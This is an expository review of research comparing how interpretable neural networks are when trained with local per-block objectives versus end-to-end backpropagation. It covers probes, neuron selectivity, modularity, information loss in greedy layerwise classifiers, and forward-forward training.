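# Are networks trained with local per-block objectives easier to interpret than end-to-end ones?

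## What separate training changes, and what "easier to interpret" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable values called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and sends the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A training procedure finds the weights from examples, so a network can do its job well while its builders have little idea how. Interpretability research tries to work out how networks produce their outputs. Most of it takes the trained network as given, but some researchers ask whether a different way of training would make networks easier to understand.

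Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. The gradient is usually computed by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output layer by layer, so the correction to a weight in the first layer depends on every layer above it. Training is end-to-end when one loss at the output adjusts all the layers in this way. Nearly all well-known networks, including large language models, are trained end-to-end.

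Local training breaks up that long backward chain. It divides the network into blocks of one or more consecutive layers and gives each block its own loss, called a local objective. Researchers have pursued this mainly to save memory, spread training over many machines, or get closer to how brains might learn. They have done far less to test whether it also makes networks easier to understand.

### Two losses and a stopped gradient

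Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, compared the two kinds of training on image classifiers. They write the end-to-end loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{E2E}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the whole network, $\theta$ stands for all its weights, $x_i$ is one of $m$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The local version is a sum over the $L$ layers:

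$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}(\theta)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_l\Big(g_l\big(f_l(\operatorname{StopGrad}(z_{l-1,i}))\big),\,y_i\Big)$$

Here $z_{l-1,i}$ is the list of activations from the previous layer, and $g_l$ is a small extra network discussed below. On the forward pass, StopGrad leaves the activations unchanged. On the backward pass, it treats them as constants, so the gradient stops there, which is called gradient isolation. Each term in the loss can therefore adjust only its own layer and that layer's extra network, so the single formula splits into $L$ separate problems.

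The same recipe works for blocks of any size. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, apply it to language models cut into two or four blocks. They note that with a single block the formula is exactly end-to-end training, so the two methods differ only in degree. When they cut a 24-layer model into four blocks, the six layers in each block still learn by ordinary backpropagation from a shared loss, and whatever makes end-to-end networks hard to interpret can still occur within a block.

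The extra network $g_l$, called an auxiliary head, turns the activations from a block in the middle of a network into a prediction that can be scored. The head may be a single linear layer or something much larger. In the update step that *MAN++* (2025) describes, the local loss compares the head's prediction with the label, and both the head and the block beneath it take a gradient descent step on that loss, each with its own learning rate. After training, engineers usually discard all the heads except the top one. The size of the head matters for interpretability because a linear head can succeed only if the block represents the answer in a simple form. With a deep head, the block can store the answer in a more complicated form because the head can do much of the decoding.

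Local training methods also differ in when they train each layer. Greedy layerwise training, which *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) applied to a large image dataset, trains the lowest layer, freezes it, and only then trains the next layer on its fixed outputs. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) describes gradient-isolated blockwise training as a generalisation of this scheme from layers to larger modules. Sakamoto and Sato instead update all layers at every step, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it learn. No gradient crosses a boundary under either schedule. With sequential training, an inspector could in principle examine a finished block before the next one is trained.

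### A network with two weights

To see what the stopped gradient does, suppose a lower block computes $h = a \cdot x$ and an upper block computes the output $b \cdot h$. The lower block has an auxiliary head that predicts $c \cdot h$, where $c$ is the head's only weight. The loss is half the squared error. Let $x = a = c = 1$, $b = 2$, and the target be 1.

The network's output is 2, so its error is 1. The end-to-end gradient for $a$ is the error times $b$ times $x$, or $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 2$. The local gradient for $a$ uses the head's error instead. The head predicts $1 \cdot 1 = 1$, which is correct, so the local gradient is 0. The local objective therefore doesn't change the lower block, even though the network outputs twice the correct value.

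In this case the upper block can repair the damage. The gradient for $b$ is 1, and training brings $b$ down to 1 while $a$ stays fixed. End-to-end training, run in very small steps, moves both weights and settles at about $a = 0.55$ and $b = 1.82$. Both networks now give the right output, but $h$ equals the target, 1, in the locally trained network, while in the end-to-end network it is 0.55, a number whose meaning depends on what the upper block does with it. Local training is appealing because the lower block's own objective fixes the meaning of the interface, the representation that one block passes to the next. The example also suggests that the gain might be modest, since one multiplication turns 0.55 into 1 and any linear readout would recover the answer from either network.

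In practice, upper blocks cannot always make the repair, and Moon and colleagues cite two accounts of why. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, in restricted classes of functions, joint training lets upper layers correct faulty features in lower ones. They call this backward feature correction, and gradient isolation prevents it. Wang and colleagues argue that a greedy local loss can lead a block to discard information that later blocks need and cannot recover through training.

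### Gradients, objectives and roles

Discussions of local training tend to conflate three choices that an engineer can make separately: where gradients flow, which objective a block gets, and whether the designer used that objective to give the block a job (an assigned role).

Inception v3, an image classifier from the 2010s, has an auxiliary branch partway up that contributes to training and that engineers can remove afterwards (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*). Inception has no gradient isolation despite this extra, seemingly local objective, because the layers beneath the branch receive gradients from both the branch and the main output.

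Isolated blocks can be trained on very different objectives. *The Price of Locality* (2026) lists local methods that classify the input at every layer, others that contrast matching with mismatched examples, and others that predict neighbouring patches of an image. Isolated blocks can also influence one another during training without an end-to-end gradient. In Counter-Current Learning, a separate path carries feedback derived from the labels across layers, and in Layer Collaboration, adjacent layers share an accumulated offset.

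Training blocks separately need not give them different roles. Sakamoto and Sato use the same loss at every layer, so every layer has the same job. Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, have a component that must output concepts chosen by people. Designers can also steer parts of a network towards particular jobs without isolating blocks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Cloud and colleagues that encourages modularity by masking gradients according to the training data.

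If a network with isolated blocks and human-labelled concepts turns out to be easy to interpret, it is hard to tell whether the isolation helped, because the labels alone may explain the result. A clean test of isolation would keep the architecture, heads and objectives fixed and change only whether the gradient stops at the boundary between blocks.

### Four tests

Interpretability researchers measure several different properties, and a network can improve on one without improving on the others. Four of these properties matter most for comparing local with end-to-end training.

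The easiest sense of interpretability to measure is whether a block's output can be read. The standard tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio fit $\operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$ to predict the label from the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$. They block the probe's gradient so that training the probe doesn't change the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained end to end on ImageNet, the probe's error fell from 94% near the bottom to 31% near the top, with almost no increases along the way, although the loss had no term rewarding this in the intermediate layers.

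The improvement with depth comes from a change in the information's format, since a layer can only keep or lose the information it receives. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the picture file. The dump contains more information, but only the picture would help a person in danger. Their work also shows that a probe can easily make a network seem to have learned more than it has. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the random layers of the untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore recommend control tasks, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones.

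When a block is trained locally with a linear auxiliary head, that head is a linear probe whose gradients also update the block. Probing the block for class labels therefore tests it on its own training objective, so a good score is almost guaranteed. Probing for something the local objective never rewarded would be more informative.

A second property is the selectivity of single neurons. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scores a neuron by taking its mean activation for the class that drives it hardest, $\mu_{\max}$, and its mean over the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

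$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index ranges from 0, for a neuron equally active for all classes, to 1, for a neuron active for only one class. A neuron that holds a little information about every class scores low, so the index is a poor measure of how much information a neuron carries.

A high selectivity score is also weaker evidence of interpretability than it looks. Most people want a monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single concept that a person can name. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, contrast this with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations,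 nearly at right angles to the others, which causes some interference. The selectivity index can detect only the classes in the dataset. If the dataset has one class for birds, a neuron that responds to beaks, to feathers and to the sky behind them could get an excellent score without being monosemantic.

Separability concerns larger parts of the network, and whether each does its own job, so that someone could study or change it alone. The general word for this is modularity, which can be structural or functional. Structural modularity is measured from the network's wiring. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, examines how well a network divides into clusters, in the hope that engineers could then make sense of them. Functional modularity depends on what each part does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation"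 when a function consistently uses only one part of a system, and "modularity" when that specialisation is very pronounced.

Wiring turns out to be a poor guide to function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the halves and measured structural modularity with a standard index, $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with what chance would produce. For this network

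$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 for full interconnection up to a limit of one half for none.

They then measured specialisation in three ways. They froze the network and retrained a narrow readout from one half to name a given digit. They searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each half. And they held one digit fixed while varying the other, and measured how similar each half's activity stayed. On all three measures, the halves showed little or no specialisation at $Q = 0.35$, which looks like strong separation. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections remained; on the weight measure, it rose substantially below about 11%.

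Béna and Goodman trained both halves together, so their result applies only indirectly to local training. Still, a stop-gradient removes no connections, so a locally trained network has the same wiring as its end-to-end counterpart, often with a full-width interface between blocks. Any gain in functional separation would therefore have to come from what the blocks learn.

The most demanding test is whether a researcher can trace a computation causally from one block to the next. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on an input $x$, replaces the activations of some component $S$ with values from a different run, and records the change in a score $M$, such as the network's preference for the right answer:

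$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Path patching does this for a single connection, so it can isolate what one component in a lower block contributes to one component in an upper block. A proposed mechanism is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else carries corrupted values. Barez and colleagues estimate that a mechanism found this way typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Gradient isolation doesn't change the forward pass, so a locally trained network has as many forward paths to check as an end-to-end one.

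Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. A probe may find information that no later layer uses, such as a leftover from earlier processing. To check, researchers use amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction $w$ from the activations,

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

and tests whether the network's performance suffers. If it does, the removed information probably mattered. If it does not, the network may simply have held a second copy.

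Researchers have disagreed for longer about how much selective neurons matter. Experiments in 2018 that switched off single neurons found that class selectivity was a poor predictor of a neuron's importance to overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) instead measured accuracy class by class, and found that removing a unit selective for beds badly damaged recognition of bed-related classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objected to the method both sides used, because switching off a neuron shows what a finished network relies on, not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that networks do not need class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impairs them. The class-by-class result seems the most useful here. It shows that selective neurons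 can matter, but whether they do has to be tested, so finding that local training produces more of them does not by itself explain how the network decides.

Causal tracing can have the opposite problem. Patching may show that a certain pattern of activations in an upper block is necessary for an answer even though nobody can say what the pattern represents. Similarly, a block can do one well-defined job, separable from all the others, without anyone understanding how it does it.

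### Why local training might help, and why it might not

The best argument that locally trained networks are easier to interpret is that an inspector knows in advance what each block's output was trained to support. Sakamoto and Sato observe that local losses control the behaviour of intermediate layers directly, whereas end-to-end training specifies it only indirectly. An inspector of an end-to-end network therefore knows only that a middle layer's output was useful in some way to the layers above. If the engineers kept a local block's auxiliary head, the inspector can also use it to decode the block's output.

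Isolation also makes it simpler to explain how a block came to be as it is. Its weights depend on its inputs, its objective and its starting point. If blocks exchange no other training signals, the explanation can leave out all later blocks. This bears on a problem that Sharkey and colleagues describe. Trained networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers, and some representations may spread across several layers. They suggest that a better theory of where the natural divisions lie might let engineers train networks that come "pre-carved". Local training imposes divisions without such a theory, though the divisions an engineer chooses may not be sensible ones.

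However, a local objective restricts a block less than it appears to. The head must be able to extract a prediction, but the block can store that prediction, and anything else, in whatever form the head can decode. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* found that with deeper heads, linear readability rose more slowly in the early layers but reached a higher level in the later ones. The paper concludes that linear readability is not the only thing that makes a layer's output a good input for later layers. Insisting on readable early layers may therefore make later layers less readable.

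Giving every block the same objective may also make a network less separable. Sakamoto and Sato found that layers took on different roles under end-to-end training but behaved alike under layer-wise training. Moon and colleagues report that later blocks of their language models barely improved on what earlier blocks passed to them, a pattern they call representation myopia. A stack of blocks that all perform the same task is simple to describe, but it does not divide the task into parts that someone could study one at a time.

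Training blocks separately does nothing to prevent superposition inside a block. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to remove superposition with the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that a few dominate. More neurons became monosemantic, but the suppressed neurons stayed polysemantic, and a later normalisation step could amplify their weak signals again. The comparison with local training is loose, because the softmax linear unit constrained the activations themselves, whereas a local objective constrains only what a head can extract from them. Local training therefore leaves even more room for superposition.

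## Image classifiers in which every layer is trained to classify

Local training began as preparation for end-to-end training. In the mid-2000s researchers wanted deep networks because, as Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues argued in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, depth lets a network represent some functions with far fewer units. Hinton and colleagues had found in 2006 that training one layer at a time, without labels, gave good starting weights. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. In one case, listed on the lecture slide *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, pre-training lowered the error of a handwritten-digit classifier from 0.49% to 0.39%. Better architectures and normalisation later made it unnecessary. We can learn little from these early networks about how isolated training affects a layer, because the last stage of training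 could change every layer.

### Stacking shallow problems

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* dropped that last stage. The researchers built image classifiers one layer at a time and never went back to adjust a finished layer. They did this partly because networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, are "easier to interpret, analyze, and optimize" than deep ones. They hoped that a deep network built by solving a series of one-hidden-layer problems would inherit some of these properties.

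Each new layer is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image, and it sets negative results to zero. The simplest auxiliary head averages the activations over each quarter of the image and applies a linear classifier, so the new layer and its head form a network with one hidden layer. The researchers label this case $k=1$. For $k=2$ and $k=3$, the head has one and two convolutional layers, respectively.

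The properties that carry over are mathematical guarantees. One is that a new layer need not make the training error worse. It could simply copy its input, since setting negative values to zero changes nothing in a list that has none, and the previous head would then work as before. Another is that small failures do not snowball. Suppose training brings every layer within $\epsilon$ of the best solution to its own problem. Under assumptions that limit how far a layer can stretch the differences between its inputs, the final representation $\hat{x}_J$ of a network with $J$ layers stays close to the ideal one $x_J^*$:

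$$\lVert x_J^*-\hat{x}_J\rVert=\mathcal{O}(J^2\epsilon)$$

Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples the possible error.

These results show that training works, but not what any layer represents. The comparison with shallow networks is also weaker than it looks when the aim is to understand a particular trained model. A person can look at the first layer's filters because they act on pixels. The fifth layer also solves a shallow problem, but its inputs are the outputs of four learned layers, so its weights mean nothing to someone who doesn't already know what those inputs represent.

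The networks were accurate for the time. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, an eight-layer network with $k=1$ labelled 58.1% of the validation images correctly. AlexNet, the end-to-end network that did much to popularise deep learning in 2012, got 56.5%. With $k=3$ the figure rose to 69.7%. The cleanest comparison used a standard architecture, VGG-11, which reached 67.6% with local training and 67.9% with end-to-end training. Much deeper end-to-end networks were still well ahead; ResNet-152 reached 78.3%.

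In the $k=2$ and $k=3$ networks, most of the parameters were in the last head, which stayed in the finished model, so a large part of the network had learned by ordinary backpropagation. The size of this head doesn't seem to have mattered much for accuracy. When the researchers cut its width from 2,048 to 512, the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell only from 88.7% to 88.5%.

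With $k=1$, the heads' top-five accuracy rose from about 23% at the first layer to about 80% at the eighth, almost linearly over the first five layers.

The most informative probe used Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 object categories that had played no part in training. The researchers fitted linear classifiers to the layers of the $k=1$ ImageNet network and tested them on this dataset. Accuracy was 45.5% from the first layer, 70.0% from the third and 82.6% from the eighth, similar to published results for an end-to-end AlexNet. So the local objectives had produced visual features useful for more than predicting the training labels, but nobody examined what those features were.

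Layers trained in isolation could also be made smaller, which leaves an inspector fewer filters to examine. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the researchers removed half of the 128 filters in each layer as soon as they had trained it, then retrained only its head. The resulting network scored 87.6%, against 87.5% for an end-to-end network of the same final shape. However, end-to-end networks can often lose filters too.

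### What early blocks throw away

Classifying well at every layer turns out to be a poor way to prepare for the next one. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, divided a ResNet-32 into $K$ blocks and gave each block a linear classifier as its head. (A ResNet is a network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.) They trained all the blocks simultaneously on CIFAR-10. The more finely they divided the network, the worse it did:

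| Number of blocks | 1 (end-to-end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

Linear probes predicted the class much more accurately from the early blocks of the locally trained network than from the same layers of the end-to-end network. But the later blocks added very little accuracy, while the end-to-end network kept improving with depth and eventually overtook the locally trained one.

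To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information about the image and its class each layer retained. For the image, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's activations and measured the quality of the reconstruction. For the class, they trained a new ResNet-32 on the activations and measured its test accuracy. In the end-to-end network, information about the class stayed level throughout, while information about the image gradually fell. In the locally trained networks, both dropped sharply in the first few blocks.

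Their explanation is that a small early block cannot extract all the information in an image about its class. Its loss rewards only what its own head can use immediately, so the block discards the rest, including details that a deeper network could have used to classify the image. An early layer in an end-to-end network can keep both useful and useless detail, because it is not trained to classify images by itself.

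In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto photographs at one of 64 positions, so that every image had three labels: the digit, the background and the position. They trained each network to predict one of these labels. The end-to-end networks kept the information about their label at every depth, whereas the networks with four local blocks usually lost some of it.

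"Information" here means what a new ResNet-32 could recover. A low score could mean that the details were gone, or that they remained in a form the ResNet-32 could not decode. This distinction hardly matters for accuracy, since the later blocks face much the same decoding problem, but it matters more to someone who wants to be sure that a block has discarded something.

The remedy was to make each block keep more. Ideally, a block would retain as much as possible about the image and drop only what is irrelevant to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. That irrelevant part is too hard to isolate, so Wang and colleagues derived a substitute that a program can compute. Every block except the last minimises

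$$\lambda_1\,\mathcal{R}_w(x\mid h)+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log q_\psi(y_i\mid h_i)$$

where $h$ is the block's output, $\mathcal{R}_w$ is the error of a decoder that tries to rebuild the image $x$ from it, and $q_\psi(y_i\mid h_i)$ is the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between keeping and classifying. A variant replaces the second term with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes the others apart.

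With sixteen blocks, this lowered the ResNet-32's error from 24.59% to 14.23%, or to 12.75% with the contrastive loss. Reconstruction accounts for only part of the improvement, since a comparison method with the same larger heads and no reconstruction term reached 16.21%. The gap to end-to-end training closed only when the blocks were large. A ResNet-110 split into two blocks had an error of 6.42%, against 6.50% end to end, but each block contained dozens of layers trained together by backpropagation. With sixteen blocks, the same network's error was 9.90%.

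The reconstruction term both helps and hinders interpretability. It provides a decoder that turns a block's output back into a picture, which shows fairly directly what the block has kept. But it also makes the block's task vaguer, because the output has to carry background, position and anything else that helps to rebuild the image, and later blocks can use any of it for purposes that no objective specifies. The best settings also made the blocks' tasks less alike. In tests on the first and third of four blocks, the first did better with less weight on classification and the third with more.

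Another remedy is to widen the blocks, which researchers have tried on self-supervised networks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation*, locate the trouble elsewhere, in a conflict between neighbouring objectives. The loss on the lower layer moves the interface in one direction, and the loss on the upper layer may need it to move in another. For two layers trained at the same time, they prove that

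$$\mathcal{L}_2^{(i+1)}-\mathcal{L}_2^{*}\;\le\;(1-\alpha\mu)\big(\mathcal{L}_2^{(i)}-\mathcal{L}_2^{*}\big)+\alpha\,\lVert\epsilon^{(i)}\rVert^2,\qquad \epsilon=\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal{L}_2-\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal{L}_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_2^{(i)}$ is the upper layer's loss after $i$ steps, $\mathcal{L}_2^{*}$ is its lowest possible value, and $\alpha$ and $\mu$ are positive constants that depend on the learning rate and the shape of the loss. The first term on the right shrinks at every step. The second depends on $\epsilon$, the difference between the upper loss's gradient for the lower layer's weights $\theta_1$ and the gradient actually used to update them. In the two-weight network described earlier, those gradients began at 2 and 0, so $\epsilon$ was 2. Under end-to-end training, $\epsilon$ is always zero. A large $\epsilon$ removes the guarantee of progress, but the network can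 still learn, as it did in that small example, where the upper weight corrected the error.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that trains each layer to match its gradient at the interface with the layer below to the lower layer's own gradient there. The lower layer's gradient is stored and passed forward, so no learning signal passes back. With this penalty, local training came close to end-to-end accuracy on ImageNet and used over 40% less memory. The word "interpretable" in the title refers to the method's theoretical rationale and does not mean that people can interpret the layers. If anything, the penalty makes it slightly harder to explain how a block got its weights, because they now depend on its neighbour's objective as well as its own.

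### The same job at every depth

Sakamoto and Sato went further than the others in comparing the insides of the two kinds of network. They used VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet50, in order of increasing depth, and divided each as finely as its architecture allowed, into single layers in VGG11 and single shortcut units in the ResNets.

They tried several losses. Cross-entropy penalises a head for giving the correct class a low probability. Supervised contrastive loss is the kind Wang and colleagues used. Similarity matching compares every pair of images and is lower when images with similar labels have similar activations. Signal propagation needs no head at each layer; it sends the labels through the network alongside the images and matches the two sets of similarities. The table gives the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, across head sizes (and, for signal propagation, across its two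 versions).

| Model | End-to-end, cross-entropy | End-to-end, contrastive | Local, cross-entropy | Local, contrastive | Local, similarity matching | Local, signal propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 82.4 |
| ResNet18 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 58.0 |
| ResNet50 | 94.7 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 51.7 |

Depth helped the end-to-end networks much more than the locally trained ones. Going from VGG11 to ResNet50 with cross-entropy added 3.2 points end to end and 1.1 points locally. The heads also made a large difference, raising VGG11 with the contrastive loss from 60.6% with no head to 89.1% with a two-layer head.

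When ResNet50 was trained end-to-end with cross-entropy, a linear probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. Under local training, it jumped in the early layers and then stayed flat, so most of the later layers did not improve it. Moon and colleagues' language models show the same pattern. Both of Sakamoto and Sato's networks ended up separating the training images perfectly, but the end-to-end one did better on new images.

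Sakamoto and Sato tested whether the later layers were receiving useful features but being held back by their local losses. They kept the locally trained layers up to the point where the curve went flat and retrained everything above it end to end. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, far short of the 94.8% reached when the whole network was trained end to end. The retrained part was shallower than a full network, which may account for some of the shortfall, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' account of early information loss well.

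Training a layer to classify can make it discard information that later layers need. In one constructed example, points lie on a plane, with one class on a large circle, mostly to the right, and the other on a small circle, mostly to the left. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly. However, the first layer and its head are both linear, so the head can only split the plane along a straight line, and the best split is left against right. The vertical coordinate doesn't help with that split, so the training signal for it averages out to zero, while a standard penalty on large weights keeps shrinking the weights that carry that coordinate. Eventually the layer flattens the plane onto a line. Some points from the two circles then coincide, and no later layer can tell them apart.

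To follow this kind of loss in real networks, Sakamoto and Sato needed a measure of how strongly a layer's activations depend on the image and on the label. The usual choice, mutual information, can be infinite in a network without randomness and is hard to estimate with so many neurons. They used the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or nHSIC, which works by comparing similarities. Take a batch of $m$ images and record how similar each pair is in a table $K$. Record how similar the activations are for each pair in a second table, $L$. If the pairs that are alike in one table tend to be alike in the other, the activations depend on the images. The basic version is

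$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}$$

where $H$ subtracts averages, so that only the variation counts, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the agreement between the tables. Normalising adjusts for how much each set of data varies by itself. Replacing the table of image similarities with one that records which images share a class gives the dependence on the label. Because estimates from small batches are biased, Sakamoto and Sato avoid comparing the values of different layers and look at how each layer's value changes during training.

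In ResNet18, the middle layers' dependence on the image and on the label rose and then fell under both kinds of training. In the last layers, the end-to-end network's dependence on the label stayed high and its dependence on the image fell slightly, whereas both fell in the locally trained network, as they had in the middle. Sakamoto and Sato call the end-to-end pattern layer-role differentiation because some layers compress while others preserve the information needed for the answer.

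They also tested whether rewarding locally trained layers for preserving the image would help, by adding a term to each local loss that favored a higher nHSIC. This raised nHSIC in every layer alike, but accuracy got worse. That seems to conflict with the gains from Wang and colleagues' reconstruction term, although the two experiments used different heads and measured what a layer retained in different ways. A layer that just copies its input preserves everything about the image without doing anything useful.

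Training the layers one after another did not produce different roles either, and it lowered accuracy. ResNet18 with linear heads reached 89.3% when all the layers learned together and 86.6% when each waited for the one below to finish. Anyone who wants to examine each layer before the next is trained would have to accept a loss of that kind.

### Known jobs and distinct roles

Every layer in these locally trained classifiers has the same known objective, which is to classify the image. Knowing this explains very little about how the network gets from pixels to "horse", because most of the progress happens in the first few layers, before probe accuracy levels off, and the objective doesn't specify how those layers achieve it.

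If the later layers add little accuracy, an engineer can remove them and use an earlier head. In the eight-layer ImageNet network with $k=1$, stopping after six layers lowered top-five accuracy only from 79.7% to 78.8%. This leaves fewer layers to understand, but the remaining six are as hard to interpret as before.

In end-to-end training, by contrast, the layers seem to divide the work, but no one chose the division or labelled what each layer does. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that layer-wise training could make networks more interpretable by letting designers specify a role for each layer. They observe that current methods give up this advantage by using the same objective for every layer.

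In these experiments, a layer's "role" refers only to how two numbers change. Saying that a layer "compresses its input while staying informative about the label" describes how much information the layer keeps, but not which information. A layer that detects fur and one that detects wheels could follow identical curves. The uniform curves of the locally trained layers therefore do not prove that those layers compute the same thing.

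nHSIC is also blind to one of the properties that interpretability researchers care about most. As Sakamoto and Sato compute it, it depends on the activations only through the distances between them. Rotating the whole space of activations leaves those distances unchanged, and so leaves the score unchanged. But a rotation can turn a layer of monosemantic neurons into one where every neuron responds to a mixture. Linear probes have the same limitation, because a probe can undo the rotation. The probe curves and dependence scores therefore cannot settle whether local training makes single neurons easier or harder to name.

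Not every end-to-end network developed layers with distinct roles. Sakamoto and Sato found no such compression in VGG11 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. They also found none in a vision transformer, although its accuracy was too low to settle much. An end-to-end ResNet18 trained with the contrastive loss showed a uniform decline across its layers, much like the local networks, yet that loss gave higher accuracy in their comparison than cross-entropy (95.7% against 93.9%). The pattern therefore depends on the loss and the architecture as well as on whether gradients cross between layers, and a network evidently does not need it to classify well.

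Wang and colleagues' images of digits pasted onto photographs are closer to what someone inspecting a network would want. Each image has three labels that a person can name, so probing for all three at every depth could support a statement such as "by this layer the network has dropped the position and kept the digit". They used the images to show that local blocks lose information they need. Comparing the same measurements layer by layer could also show whether either kind of training divides the work among layers in a way that a person could describe.

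## Forward-forward networks and their category-specific neurons

Probe accuracy and dependence scores describe whole layers, so they don't show whether local training gives single neurons a meaning that a person can name. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from networks trained with the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in a 2022 preprint as a method closer than backpropagation to how a brain might learn.

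### Judging whether a label fits

Most of the local classifiers described so far had auxiliary heads that predicted the label. Forward-forward instead puts the label into the input, and each layer learns to detect whether the label matches the image. Hinton tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. He used the first ten pixels of each image to represent the ten digits and switched on one of them as the label. The image is a positive example if that label is correct and a negative example otherwise.

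A layer gives its answer through its total activity. Its goodness, $G$, is the sum of its squared activations. Brenig and Timofte (2023), in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, convert this into the probability that an example is positive:

$$p(\text{positive})=\sigma\Big(\sum_j y_j^2-\theta\Big)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with zero becoming one half. With the usual penalty for yes-or-no predictions, the layer's loss on a positive and a negative example is

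$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+e^{\theta-G_{\text{pos}}}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{G_{\text{neg}}-\theta}\big)$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a threshold of 4. An image of a 7, labelled as a 7, produces the activations (2, 0, 1, 0). The goodness is 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is 1 above the threshold, so the probability is about 0.73. The same image labelled as a 3 produces (1, 0, 1, 0), with a goodness of 2 and a probability of about 0.12. The layer classifies both correctly, and its loss is 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.44. More training would raise the first goodness and lower the second.

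The negative examples are essential. *Stochastic Forward-Forward Learning through Representational Dimensionality Compression* (2025) points out that if training only raised goodness, every neuron would end up as active as possible regardless of the input.

The length of the first layer's activation vector already separates positive from negative examples, so a second layer could get the right answer just by measuring it, unless the vector is normalised first. Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, describe a version that divides each activation by the root mean square of the layer. In the example, (2, 0, 1, 0) becomes about (1.79, 0, 0.89, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes about (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0). Both now have a goodness of 4, so the next layer has to use the relative sizes of the activations. In Hinton's words,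 "only the orientation is passed to the next layer". Someone who inspects only the normalised activations passed between layers therefore can't see the first layer's own answer.

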